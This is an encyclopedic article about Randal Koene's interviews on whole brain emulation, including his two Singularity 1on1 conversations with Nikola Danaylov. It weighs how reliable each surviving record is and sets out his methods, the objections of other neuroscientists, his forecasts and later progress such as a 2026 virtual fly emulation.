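# Randal Koene's podcast interviews, including Singularity 1on1 with Nikola Danaylov

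## Randal Koene and the surviving record of his interviews

Randal A. Koene is a Dutch neuroscientist and neural engineer who has worked toward whole brain emulation since about 1994. Whole brain emulation means reproducing the working of a particular brain in another medium closely enough that it does what the original would do. Koene and the physicist Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies, a nonprofit that keeps a roadmap of the required research and tries to bring the right researchers together. From 2011 on, he also explained emulation to the public in long audio and video interviews, starting with two conversations with Nikola Danaylov on the podcast Singularity 1on1.

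Some of these interviews have transcripts, while the only text for others is a paragraph or two of promotion. How firmly anyone can attribute a view to Koene therefore depends a good deal on which interview it comes from.

### From electrical engineering to Carboncopies

In Carboncopies' *Mind Uploading in Popular Culture Part I* (2019), Koene gave Allen Sulzen, host of the foundation's podcast, his fullest account of how he came to neuroscience. He said he was interested in the brain before he knew that neuroscience existed. He was partly inspired by Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars*, in which computers store a city and its people as information and can rebuild either one. Koene concluded that the brain was complicated but not magical, so he began with physics and only later realized that the work would be in neuroscience.

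Biographies of Koene differ slightly on his degrees. Danaylov, writing as Socrates (2012), listed a master's in electrical engineering from Delft, with a specialization in information theory, and a doctorate in computational neuroscience from McGill University in *Randal Koene on the Ethics of Mind Uploading*. He also described Koene as a former professor at Boston University's Center for Memory and Brain. The biography attached to Foresight Institute's *Neurotech*, a recorded question session, lists physics in Amsterdam, a master's in AI and a postdoctoral post in Boston. The physics matches what Koene told Sulzen, but the AI degree looks like a mistake, because Koene also told Sulzen that he had worked on information theory "in electrical engineering". His exact title in Boston remains unclear.

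Koene chose to research memory for a reason that bears directly on emulation: "Everything that is personal about us is a type of memory," he told Sulzen. He meant the way someone walks or plays the piano as much as what happened on Wednesday. He took his definition from physics, where memory is any operation with hysteresis, meaning that past events affect future output. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, qualify because they change with use.

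Koene then described two storage systems that a modeller has to handle together. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds long-term memories as patterns spread over many synapses. The hippocampus, a structure deeper in the brain, has small groups of neurons that become active for one specific event. These neurons point to the cortical patterns that were active at the time and switch them on again, but they do not store what the event meant. People who lose the hippocampus keep their established memories and have great trouble making new ones. Koene built models of this system at McGill and then in Boston, adding the prefrontal cortex, where he also studied problem solving. He admitted that others might reasonably start from movement or the body, but for people interested in mind uploading, he would "focus on memory first".

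From 2008 to 2010 he directed the neural engineering department at Tecnalia, a large private research organization in Spain. The plan there was to build probes that could detect activity in the hippocampus and cortex, but the funding was lost in the financial crisis. He then moved to Silicon Valley and joined Halcyon Molecular, a nanotechnology company working on DNA sequencing. Danaylov introduced him as its director of analysis in both December 2011 and April 2012. Carboncopies was already running by then. The foundation's own press list, Carboncopies' *Media*, includes coverage from 2010 by the technology site KurzweilAI.

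Two years later his titles had changed. MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) introduced him as chief executive of Carboncopies and of NeuraLink Co., a neural interface company. NeuraLink Co. was separate from Neuralink, which Elon Musk and several partners founded in 2016, and Koene's title is not evidence that he had a role at Musk's company. He was also science director of the 2045 Initiative, through which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov hoped to move human minds into artificial bodies by 2045. When Sulzen interviewed him in January 2019, he was chairman of Carboncopies.

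### Emulation, uploading and simulation

Danaylov credited Koene with coining the phrase "whole brain emulation" on his website MindUploading.org. Koene then belonged to a working group that met at Oxford in 2007 and produced the first roadmap under that name.

"Mind uploading" is the older, popular phrase for moving a person's mind to another medium by any method. Koene distinguished it from whole brain emulation in Knowing Neurons' *Uploading the Brain* (2018), a podcast episode for a general audience. He said that "mind uploading" comes from science fiction and describes the experience of waking up in a new body or a virtual one. In his words, it "doesn't really say anything about the science or technology" and is "almost a spiritual thing". Whole brain emulation refers to the engineering task. He did not think confusing the terms mattered much, and six months later Carboncopies put "mind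 uploading" in the title of its own episode with him.

"Substrate-independent mind" is Koene's term for a mind that can run on more than one kind of hardware, including the biological brain. Zach, the host of the Auxoro podcast, introduced the episode *Randal Koene (neuroscientist)* by quoting the foundation's definition, in which a person's cognitive processes are "no longer tied to a single version of the brain's processing architecture". Whole brain emulation is one route to such a mind, and Koene spends most of his time on it.

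Koene also distinguishes emulation from simulation, terms that many people outside the field treat as synonyms. He uses "simulation" for a generic brain model built from statistical data. In his first interview with Danaylov, which Carboncopies summarized in *SIM video podcast interview with Dr. Randal A. Koene*, he cited Henry Markram's Blue Brain project and Dharmendra Modha's SyNAPSE project at IBM as then-current examples. Such models can show how brain tissue behaves in general, but they don't represent any particular person. An emulation needs data from the individual whose brain it is meant to reproduce.

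Koene borrowed the word "emulation" from computing. His example in 2018 was a programmer who writes an Android app on a PC or a Mac. The programmer runs an emulator, a program that reproduces the workings of the phone on the desktop machine, so that the app behaves there as it will on a phone. The app stands for a person's thoughts, the phone for the biological brain and the PC for whatever replaces it. Some years earlier, *Popular Science* had quoted him comparing emulation to running a Macintosh on a PC, "kind of like platform-independent code", in a passage republished as McGill University's *Uploading humanity to a computer*.

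The comparison conveys half of Koene's definition well, namely that the test is whether the thing runs as it did before, whatever it runs on. It fits the other half less well. An Android emulator imitates a model of phone, and any owner's apps will run on it. A brain is not so clearly divided into a device and its contents, since on Koene's account memories sit in the synapses, which are part of the machinery. Emulating a brain would therefore require measuring one person's brain in detail, and the analogy makes that step look easier than it is.

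Koene linked emulation just as closely to neural prostheses, which take over the function of a damaged part of the nervous system. He told Knowing Neurons that both are meant to carry out processing that a piece of the brain would otherwise do. On this view, a whole brain emulation is a prosthesis that takes over the function of the entire brain.

### What survives of the interviews

Koene's spoken wording survives in two transcripts. In one, Knowing Neurons edited his answers into a narrated programme with two other neuroscientists, Adrienne Fairhall and Rafael Yuste, who both doubted that uploading would work. The producers left out the questions, and Koene's first answer begins "Yeah, because". The transcript is therefore good evidence of what he said but weaker evidence of what he was responding to. He also does not get to answer Fairhall or Yuste. The other transcript, of a 2019 conversation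 with Sulzen, includes the questions, and Koene talks for minutes at a stretch. But Sulzen was hosting the foundation's own show and hardly pressed him, and much of the episode is about the film *Transcendence*.

The first Danaylov interview survives less directly, as *SIM video podcast interview with Dr. Randal A. Koene*, a question-by-question paraphrase in six parts on a Carboncopies site. Koene co-founded Carboncopies, so it had good reason to get his positions right, and the topics match the list that Danaylov published. It had less reason to keep a hesitation or an awkward exchange. The writer also added material after the answer about timelines, first a remark that Koene had explained the same thing in a talk in Hong Kong, and then a paragraph on what his "recent efforts" had emphasized, without indicating whether he said any of it to Danaylov. The paraphrase is usable evidence of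 what Koene held in December 2011, but not of how strongly he put it.

The only written record of the second Danaylov interview is a list of topics. Socrates listed personal identity, multiple uploads, access to the technology and several others, but did not say what Koene thought about them. His site still offers the audio of both interviews, and anyone who wants Koene's answers from April 2012 has to listen to the recording.

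Much the same is true of most of the later podcasts. Daniel Faggella interviewed Koene in June 2014 for TechEmergence, which has since become The AI in Business Podcast (2014). Faggella's description mentions that futurists such as Ray Kurzweil expect uploading within a few decades, a forecast that could easily be mistaken for Koene's.

Paul Middlebrooks recorded a longer conversation in 2021 with Koene and Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on preserving brains. According to the time stamps in the show notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 103 Randal Koene and Ken Hayworth* (2021), the three spent about six and a half minutes comparing two methods. One is to scan a preserved brain and build a copy from the scan, and the other is to replace a living brain piece by piece. The time stamps don't show which method Koene preferred that day.

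The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published a list of takeaways from its question session. This is the hardest text to classify because nobody has marked who said what. Some items read like Koene's answers, such as the claim that whole brain emulation is "near-term in a historical context". Another, on how brain technology might develop under "a Chinese ethical framework", could as easily be a question from the audience. The list is therefore a poor basis for quoting Koene, though it is fair evidence of what the session covered.

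Some of the interviews are also hard to date. The published descriptions of Zach's two Auxoro episodes give no dates, though Auxoro's listing labels the second one "Round 2". The date field for the Foresight session is blank. SingularityNET, a project that runs a decentralized marketplace for AI, released its interview, *The Ethics, Challenges, and Future of Whole Brain Emulation & AGI*, no later than 24 August 2024. The Lifeboat Foundation (2024) listed it on that date, next to a video conversation between Koene and his friend Keith Wiley, who writes on the metaphysics of uploading.

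The table lists the main interviews by date, with the undated ones at the end. The length given for the first interview comes from the feed of Danaylov's show, now called Singularity.FM.

| Date | Programme | Host | Length | Form of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Singularity 1on1, first interview | Nikola Danaylov | 1 h 11 min | Detailed paraphrase; topic list |
| April 2012 | Singularity 1on1, second interview | Nikola Danaylov | Unknown | Topic list |
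| June 2014 | TechEmergence, now The AI in Business Podcast | Daniel Faggella | 34 min | Short description |
| July 2018 | Knowing Neurons | Narrated; Alexa Erdogan wrote and produced it | Unknown | Edited transcript |
| January 2019 | Carboncopies podcast, episode 6 | Allen Sulzen | Unknown | Transcript |
| April 2021 | Brain Inspired | Paul Middlebrooks | 1 h 27 min | Show notes, time stamps |
| August 2024 or earlier | SingularityNET | Unknown | Over 32 min | Description, time stamps |
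| Undated | Auxoro, two episodes | Zach | Unknown | Descriptions |
| Undated | Foresight Institute question session | Unknown | Unknown | List of takeaways |

Koene gave more interviews than these. Carboncopies' *Interviews* is a bare list of nine titles. *Features*, an older catalogue of recordings, includes a November 2014 conversation with Richard Peritz and an undated one with Liz Parrish for the BioTrove podcast. The latest dated interview is from August 2024. He may well have given others in 2025 or 2026, so the most recent views in this set could be two years old or more.

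Two written interviews are useful for comparison with the podcasts. Koene answered questions from the technology blog Next Big Future in 2011 and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, in March 2014. Both interviews are dated and preserve his own phrasing, from years for which mostly summaries and descriptions of the podcasts survive. Because he could revise his written answers before publication, a more careful tone in them need not mean that he had changed his mind.

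## The two Singularity 1on1 interviews with Nikola Danaylov, 2011 and 2012

Nikola Danaylov, a Bulgarian-born futurist in Toronto who also goes by "Socrates", has interviewed scientists, writers and philosophers about the future of technology since 2009. His podcast includes more than 300 conversations, according to his site, Singularity Weblog.

In *Randal Koene*, Danaylov (2011) introduced his first conversation with Koene by claiming that mind uploading is not science fiction. A listener's blog post supplements the Carboncopies paraphrase for one passage.

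### Feasible, and perhaps plannable

In the paraphrase, Koene reasons that because the brain is a biological machine, engineers can reproduce its mechanisms in another device. He adds that there is no magical ingredient to wait for and that the work would not take hundreds of years.

Koene agreed that the brain is poorly understood but denied that this was an obstacle to rebuilding it. He gave his reasons in a lecture in Moscow two months later, which a blogger transcribed as *Global 2045* (Koene, 2012). Neuroscientists who are asked whether they understand a part of the brain will say no, he argued, because they take the question to cover every strategy the brain uses, from large circuits down to single cells. But they know a good deal about how neurons work and pass signals. A modeller can therefore choose a level, such as the neuron, and treat each neuron as a black box, recording its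 inputs and outputs and looking for a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. Engineers call this system identification. The modeller can then join the boxes using a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. If the boxes and the wiring are right, the behaviour of the whole should follow, even if nobody understands it.

In the same way, someone can copy a page in a language they can't read. But they still have to know which marks count, for instance whether a dot is an accent or a speck of dirt.

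Koene's premise also supports less than the word "uploading" suggests, because a device that reproduces the brain's mechanisms should behave as the brain did but might not be conscious. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system is organized, so on their view a good emulation would almost certainly be conscious. Other philosophers think consciousness is essentially biological, in which case an upload would act like the person but experience nothing. Koene leaned toward functionalism. In the paraphrase, he credits Arthur C. Clarke's novel with the idea that "being" consists of information and its processing, but he offers no argument against the biological view.

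Calling emulation "plannable" is a much stronger claim than calling it possible. The word comes from a paragraph the paraphrase writer added, so Koene may not have used it with Danaylov. But his closing message was similar, that emulation is a concrete objective with projects based on current science and engineering. According to the added paragraph, researchers already know which data they need, how to measure them, which tools that requires, how to build those tools, and what they will have at the end.

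The neuroscientist Michael Graziano wrote that there are "no laws of physics to prevent" uploading, but that working out the details may take centuries. The passage is reproduced in *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* (2019).

Koene himself gave good evidence against the claim that researchers know which data they need. In August 2012 Adam Ford interviewed him in a Melbourne park and published a transcript in *SIM, Emulation, Structure & Function*. "We really don't know yet how precise that resolution needs to be," Koene said. He leaned toward modelling every neuron but said that modelling clusters of neurons might be enough. He also didn't know whether a model needs each synapse or only the total strength of the connection between two neurons. He said the new tools for recording activity from many neurons at once "don't exist yet".

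His answer was to find out by experiment. Researchers would start by modeling only the brain, using simple signals such as spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. If the model failed, they would add finer detail or more of the nervous system. This is a reasonable way to do research, and they could plan the first few steps. But each failure would make the project bigger, so nobody could have said in 2011 how large it would be.

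The biologist PZ Myers thought one popular version of the project was hopeless. In *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), he discussed the proposal to slice a preserved brain, scan the slices and build an accurate simulation from them. "It won't. It can't," he wrote, citing his experience with zebrafish brains a few hundred microns long.

Koene had already conceded part of this in Moscow. Parts of a microscope image are out of focus, he said, and the knife that cuts the slices leaves characteristic errors that accumulate. Networks of neurons cope well with random errors but badly with systematic ones. Koene thought that repairing the finished model by tuning all 100 billion neurons at once would be too big a problem even for future quantum computers. He wanted to divide the brain into small subsystems and record what each one does, so that modellers could correct each piece separately.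 That is a good answer to Myers, but it depended on recording tools that did not yet exist.

### DNA barcodes and Halcyon Molecular

Koene contrasted emulation with Blue Brain and SyNAPSE because neither drew on one individual's data, but he did not dismiss them. SyNAPSE, funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, was developing brain-like chips, and in Moscow he said an emulation might one day run on them. He also told Ford that the distinction between simulation and emulation is a choice of terms and "not really a strict difference".

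An emulation would need the connectome of one individual, and Koene thought his employer, Halcyon Molecular, could help produce it. The company was trying to read DNA by stretching out single strands and viewing them under an electron microscope. Hodgkinson (2011), in *Silicon Valley*, described a company of about 50 people, with money from Peter Thiel's Founders Fund and Elon Musk. It hoped to cut the price of reading a human genome from about $10,000 to $100, and its stated mission was to solve disease and mortality. In the paraphrase, Koene says the strength of the team convinced him to join and that its DNA tools applied directly to emulation.

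His first example was a proposal by Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory to map the brain's wiring with a DNA sequencer instead of a microscope. Zador, Dubnau and colleagues (2012), in *Sequencing the Connectome*, set out the steps:

1. Give each neuron its own random stretch of DNA, a "barcode". Twenty DNA letters allow 4²⁰ combinations, or about a million million, while a mouse brain has fewer than 100 million neurons.
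2. Put the barcodes into a virus that crosses synapses. Each neuron then contains copies of its own barcode and of barcodes from neurons that connect to it.
3. Use an enzyme to join the neuron's own barcode to each of the visiting ones. Extract the DNA and sequence it. If barcode D turns up joined to barcode B, then neurons D and B were connected.

The cost of such a map depends largely on the price of sequencing, which is why Halcyon's work mattered to Koene. Zador and colleagues estimated that the mouse cortex has 4 million neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 4 billion in total. Each connection takes 40 DNA letters, 20 for each barcode. Reading everything three times, to catch about 95% of the connections, means reading 480 billion letters. At the July 2011 price of ten cents per million letters, that would cost $48,000. For a human brain of 100 billion neurons, the same assumptions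 give about $1.2 billion.

But the map would leave out much of what an emulation needs. Zador and colleagues acknowledged that it does not show the size, number or position of the synapses. Koene thought that memories are stored in the synapses, so a list of which neurons connect, but not how strongly, would miss a large part of the person. The method also destroys the brain, because the DNA has to be extracted from the tissue.

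Zador's idea also proved hard to carry out. In *Embracing Competitive Balance*, his 2012 chapter for a book on the singularity, Koene could cite it only as a project proposal. By 2018 Zador was using barcodes to trace how far each neuron's branches reach, according to Carboncopies' *Transcending Biology*, but this method still does not identify the neurons at the other end. In *Barcoded Rabies In Situ Connectomics for high-throughput reconstruction of neural circuits*, Becalick, Blot and colleagues (2026) wrote that the idea "has been challenging to implement" in living animals. They used barcoded rabies viruses to map inputs to 385 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and found 7,814 probable connections. Boxuan Zhao's group instead anchored RNA barcodes at the synapse, then isolated and sequenced the junctions. It mapped more than 1,000 mouse neurons, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's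 *RNA barcodes enable high-speed mapping of connections in the brain*. Zador's basic idea was therefore sound, but nearly 15 years later it works on only about a thousand neurons at a time. Halcyon shut down after competitors got ahead of it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Buzz*.

Koene's other example, the molecular ticker tape, would record activity instead of wiring. Konrad Kording, then at Northwestern University, discussed the concept in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* in December 2011. An engineered enzyme copies DNA inside a neuron and makes mistakes that depend on the neuron's activity, so sequencing the copy later can show when the neuron was active. In Moscow, Koene expected a prototype or a working system within three to 18 months. A year later, *Statistical Analysis of Molecular Signal Recording*, from the group that proposed the ticker tape, was more cautious. It calculated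 that enzymes similar to natural ones could be used to compare a neuron's activity under different conditions, but recording individual spikes would probably take sophisticated engineering of the enzyme. Koene called spikes the "currency of the brain", so he needed that level of detail.

### Milestones and the preferred route

When Danaylov asked about timelines, Koene named three near-term milestones, according to the paraphrase. Fundamental papers would appear throughout 2012, projects would begin on tools to record function inside the brain, and early prototypes of those tools would follow from the end of 2012. He gave no date for an emulated brain, saying only that the time needed depends strongly on the effort invested. The milestones therefore measure whether a field was forming, and meeting all three would not mean that emulation was close.

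Koene's best case was to upload a living brain and fully validate the result. He argued from engineering that checking an emulation takes many detailed measurements of what the original does, which can then be used to tune the copy until it matches. Working piece by piece keeps each comparison small. Collecting all the data in one step and then rebuilding everything lets errors accumulate, and if the brain is dead, there is nothing left to compare the copy with. Koene noted that anyone who builds a neural prosthesis faces the same problem.

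Koene's preference for gradual emulation is hard to reconcile with his enthusiasm for barcodes, because barcoding dissolves the brain and so can't guide the gradual emulation of that same brain. It could help researchers learn the general rules of wiring in animals, or serve the one-step method he considered less reliable.

### Reasons, dangers and the "soft take-off"

Koene traced his interest to an epiphany at 13 that people need more time and more capabilities. In the paraphrase, he tells Danaylov that uploading would protect a life against accidents by making backups possible, and would help long-lived people combine wisdom with fresh ideas. In Moscow he compared the mind to a valuable computer program, which any sensible owner would back up, repair and move to better hardware. The New Atlantis reported that in an earlier talk he called medical attempts to prevent biological death a "game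 of whack-a-mole", because each kind of decline needs its own cure. Replacing these many problems with one helps only if the one is easier to solve than all the others combined, which Koene did not show.

His longer-term reason was the survival of the species. In the abstract of his chapter on the singularity, Koene (2011) argued that evolution shaped human minds to preserve genes in Earth's biosphere, while people care more about preserving their ways of thinking. He wanted minds in a form designed to preserve those ways of thinking. He told Danaylov that humans did not evolve to handle every challenge or thrive in every environment, and that they should remain the most capable minds around. He imagined, for example, what it would be like to think in quantum computation.

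When asked about worst cases, Koene first worried that the work might never get done. Economic trouble could destroy the infrastructure it needs, and biotechnology, nanotechnology or AI could threaten human survival before uploading arrived. These risks gave him a sense of urgency. If the work succeeded, he feared that other people might own or manipulate the information that makes up a person's mind, and he expected people to need privacy controls. He also worried that someone might misuse what the research revealed, or that people preparing for such misuse might start an arms race.

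Despite all this, Koene thought the work should continue. He argued that the status quo is not safe either, and that since somebody will develop these technologies, it had better be people who worry about the consequences. But every group in an arms race can reason this way. If careful researchers hurry because others are hurrying, the race speeds up, and the slow, stepwise validation that Koene wanted is an obvious thing to cut.

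Danaylov also asked where uploading fits in the singularity, the point at which runaway AI self-improvement would leave human understanding behind. Koene found the term a bit problematic because any forecast has to account for resources and physical laws. He mainly argued that people should take part rather than stand by, which he thought would make the singularity a "soft take-off". He cited AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that there is no singularity for someone riding the wave.

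Vernor Vinge, the novelist who named the singularity, told a very similar story in Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*. When Vinge said that the world after the singularity would be unintelligible, an unnamed friend in robotics replied that anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence" would be able to understand it. Vinge agreed that this was true for people who enhance their own minds.

The remark supports only part of Koene's conclusion. "Soft take-off" usually means that AI improves slowly enough for society to adjust. Enhanced people might understand a fast take-off better than bystanders would, but it would still be fast. Uploads would also have to keep changing themselves to stay competitive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that in a society of emulations living at subsistence level, leaner competitors could drive out minds that still spend effort on culture and other things people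 value. On his account, people could take part from the beginning and still lose what they had hoped to preserve. *economic consequences of agi* summarizes his argument and his view that only a single controlling power could reliably prevent this outcome.

### Whether the upload is the same person

Danaylov asked how to treat an original and its emulation, and whether one should have more rights. In the paraphrase, Koene turns this into the more basic question "Is it really you?" He says he had long been undecided. The philosopher David Chalmers had examined continuity between a person and an upload, and Max More's dissertation had recently given Koene a more nuanced view of the self. He now thought that disruption during the procedure was significant and that the details of the process might well matter.

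*Uploading minds* (Jntweets, 2012), a listener's blog post from two weeks after the interview appeared, confirms the question and the reference to More. But in the post, the answer depends on how abrupt the differences are between the person and the copy. This differs from the test in the paraphrase, because a sudden scan could produce a copy with no differences, which would pass the listener's version but might fail the paraphrased one. Koene's position in 2011 is therefore clear only in outline. He had moved from being undecided to thinking that some ways of uploading might preserve a person better than others. Carboncopies later listed a 2015 paper on the "fallacy" of preferring gradual replacement to scanning and copying.

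The listener was not persuaded that a backup was worth having, saying "A copy of myself doesn't really do me much good". This is a fundamental objection to Koene's case for uploading, because if the copy is someone else, a backup protects that person's future and does nothing for the original.

Koene was less troubled by questions about the rights of copies. He told Danaylov that many of these questions only look new, and that societies could learn from how they had adapted their ethics before. He gave no example in either account, and it is hard to think of a close precedent for two people with an equal claim to the same past.

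### The second interview, April 2012

Danaylov returned to these questions in a second interview, which he posted on 26 April 2012 and meant to focus mainly on ethics. He listed identity, multiple uploads, access to the technology, legal and ethical frameworks, and "intelligence rights" as topics. He and Koene also discussed brain prostheses, the thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a vat, and Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which a man and his uploaded copy both go on living. Koene's answers are available only in the recording.

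The list also includes the computing power an emulation would need. Two months earlier in Moscow, Koene had given a figure of about 1.2 exaflops, or 1.2 billion billion operations per second, for a model that divides neurons into many small electrical compartments.

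## Method, progress, forecasts and funding in the other interviews

Koene only outlined a method to Danaylov. He described it more fully in writing for MIRI in March 2014 and in the talk that opened his foundation's podcast, Carboncopies' *This Is Mind Uploading and Why Humanity Needs It* (2018).

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote MIRI's questions, based several of them on the report of the 2007 Oxford workshop. Koene objected that the report was not really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with capturing the brain's structure and did not address system identification. (By 2018 he was calling it a roadmap himself.)

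### From one circuit to a whole brain

Taken together, the interview and the talk turn the black-box approach of his Moscow lecture into roughly this procedure:

1. Draw a box around a piece of brain tissue, which can be as small or as large as the modeller likes.
2. Decide which signals matter. An engineer testing an unknown digital chip reads its voltages as ones and zeros and ignores the heat it gives off. For much of the brain, Koene thought the timing and pattern of spikes might be enough.
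3. Record those signals going in and coming out while the brain is alive. This is functional recording.
4. Fit a function to each piece and join the pieces using the connectome.
5. Check that the joined pieces behave as the original tissue did.

Koene's standard example was the hippocampal prosthesis from Ted Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California. In the hippocampus, the CA3 region sends signals to the CA1 region. Berger's group recorded activity there and modelled how CA3's signals become CA1's, so that a device could do the same job when the tissue is damaged.

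Berger's models used Volterra expansions, which describe a system whose output depends on its recent past. For a single input, the general form is

$$y(t)=k_0+\sum_{i}k_1(i)\,x(t-i)+\sum_{i<j}k_2(i,j)\,x(t-i)\,x(t-j)+\dots$$

Here *x* is 1 when an input spike arrives and 0 otherwise, and *y* is the resulting push on the output neuron, which fires if *y* passes a threshold. The *k*₁ terms give the effect of one spike that arrived *i* time steps ago. The *k*₂ terms adjust for pairs of spikes, whose combined effect can be more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Fitting the model means choosing values of *k* that make its spikes match the recorded ones, which does not require knowing which receptors or ion channels are responsible.

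Modelling tissue without knowing its structure takes a lot of data. If the tissue's memory is 100 time steps long, a model with one input needs 100 values for single spikes, 4,950 for pairs and 161,700 for triples. Models with several inputs need many more, because spikes from different inputs also interact. Modellers have ways to reduce these numbers, and Koene pointed to one in 2018 when he said that the more they know about a circuit's structure, the fewer models they have to consider.

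Koene called Berger's work a proof of principle, which is fair for one circuit. But Berger knew where the signals entered and left that circuit, and anatomists had already worked out much of its wiring. Researchers know less about the signals and wiring in most of the brain. Koene told MIRI that validation would be tough if researchers chose small pieces of tissue arbitrarily, and suggested starting with the retina or a very small animal. One unattributed takeaway from his Foresight Institute session was that the hippocampal device showed promise but was still quite primitive.

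He also expected that researchers would need more than spike data in some places. His "hunch (strictly a hunch!)" was that they would collect most data at one level and look more closely at some locations or moments, for instance to distinguish receptor types. He thought it less likely that they would need to map every protein in a brain.

### Scanning a dead brain or replacing a living one

At the end of the 2018 talk, Koene described two ways to get from there to a whole brain. Patients might receive prostheses for more and more regions until nothing biological was left. Or researchers might learn to infer function from structure well enough to rebuild a brain from its map.

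These correspond to the two routes that Koene and Ken Hayworth compared in 2021, which Brain Inspired called "gradual replacement" and "scan and copy". A scan might have to be stored until someone knows how to build a working mind from it. The comparison immediately followed a discussion of aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes a brain chemically before cooling it for storage.

Scan and copy cannot include step 3 of Koene's method, because a preserved brain produces no signals. Modellers would have to infer the likely behaviour of each neuron and synapse from its shape, using a library of shapes and behaviours measured together in other brains. "We do not have these libraries," Koene said in 2018. Gradual replacement avoids that problem but needs instruments that can record in detail throughout a living human brain.

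In 2011 Koene considered the stepwise route more reliable, but progress since then has favoured the other route. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) expected that recording every neuron in a mammalian brain would remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Fixed tissue is easier to work with because a laboratory can slice and image it for as long as necessary, so they recommended learning how structure relates to function in small animals and applying the result to maps of larger brains. This is close to the second route in Koene's talk, and it still depends on living animals to build the library that relates structure to function.

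### Objections from Fairhall, Yuste and Nicolelis

Adrienne Fairhall, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told Knowing Neurons that a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, leaves out part of how memory works. A neuron can change how easily it fires by altering its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. It then responds differently to the same input for anywhere from a fraction of a second to several days, though the connectome could look identical before and after the change.

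Koene does not reply directly to Fairhall or Yuste in the episode, but the functional recording he insisted on in 2014 addresses part of Fairhall's objection. A more excitable neuron produces more output from the same input, and a recording would pick that up. But it would capture the neuron's excitability only during the recording. Learning the rules by which excitability changes requires recording for as long as the changes take, and Zanichelli and colleagues found that large recordings typically last minutes to hours.

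Fairhall also worried about neurotransmitters that act across the whole brain and convey something like urgency or joy. This complicates step 2 of Koene's method. If modellers decide that only spikes matter, they leave these chemicals out of the inputs, and the fitted function will be wrong whenever the chemistry changes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of these chemical signals.

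Fairhall did not think biology was impossible to simulate, but she said that researchers don't yet know which variables matter. Koene had told Adam Ford much the same in 2012. He proposed to find out by building models and adding detail where they failed, while Fairhall said, "I honestly just don't think it's going to happen."

Rafael Yuste of Columbia University suggested that the mind may be tied to the hardware it runs on. He argued that, similarly, nobody can copy a living thing into a computer, because being alive depends on the chemistry and physics of the material. In 2014 Koene had told MIRI that minds can probably run on different hardware, and cited patients who recover after brain damage when another part of the brain takes over the lost function. That is weak evidence against Yuste, since the function has only moved from one set of neurons to another. A silicon hippocampus that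 restored normal memory would be much better evidence, although the rest of the brain would still be biological.

Koene and Yuste were closer on method than the programme made them sound. Yuste wanted to record every neuron at once because he thought brain function emerges from groups of neurons working together. Researchers in his laboratory believed they had done this in the hydra, a small relative of jellyfish that has a simple net of neurons and no brain. Koene would have wanted the same kind of data.

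Koene responded to Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist who works on brain-machine interfaces. Muehlhauser quoted Nicolelis as saying that whole brain emulation is incomputable because the most important features of consciousness come from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells". Koene called this "a bit of a wild claim without actual evidence" and asked how Nicolelis could know that the interactions must be between biological cells rather than billions of artificial components. He also argued that brains rely heavily on mechanisms that make them predictable, such as sending spikes in bursts or having many neurons carry the same message, because otherwise their regions could not communicate.

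Koene has the stronger argument in this exchange. Computers routinely handle nonlinear equations, including the many in weather models. A weather model can produce realistic weather even though it can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. In the same way, an emulation would need to think the way the original person does, but it would not need to have exactly the thoughts that person would have had.

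The weak point in Koene's argument is his standard of success. He said that no copy is infinitely precise and that digital audio is good enough anyway. But listeners can compare a recording with the concert, while nobody can inspect an emulation's experience from outside. Muehlhauser had asked Koene to assume a standard that sets consciousness aside, whereas Nicolelis was talking about consciousness. Koene showed that Nicolelis had not proved emulation impossible, but not that an emulation which met Muehlhauser's standard would be conscious.

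### The forecasts and Eon's fly

In his written answers to Next Big Future in 2011, Koene hoped for a substrate-independent mind in 20 to 40 years (2031 to 2051), depending on effort. Fifteen years later, people who follow the field still put human emulation decades away. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, wrote in *Building Brains on a Computer* that his readers might plausibly live to see it, probably within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also calls it "likely a few decades away". On either estimate, 2031 is too early, but 2051 is still possible.

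Koene's condition about effort makes this forecast hard to refute. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so if 2051 passes without an emulated brain, he could reasonably say that very few people had worked on it.

Koene preferred the fruit fly to the roundworm *C. elegans*, the usual choice for a first emulation because it has only 302 neurons. He told MIRI that the worm's neurons don't spike and that each does such a specialized job that the worm is more like a brain with 302 regions. A fly sees and walks on legs, which makes it a better stand-in for a mammal.

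In 2014 he reasoned that if activity recording advanced over the next five years as fast as connectomics just had, a project to map and emulate a fly brain might become fundable in five to seven years and would then take eight to ten more. He concluded that the first emulations were at least 15 to 17 years away, in 2029 to 2031. His figures add up to 13 to 17 years, which would make the earliest date 2027.

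In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems appeared to beat even that when it released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation to a virtual body.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections taken from the connectome of an adult fly. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds, the software feeds sensory signals from the virtual body into the brain and reads a few output neurons, including two that steer and one that sets forward speed.

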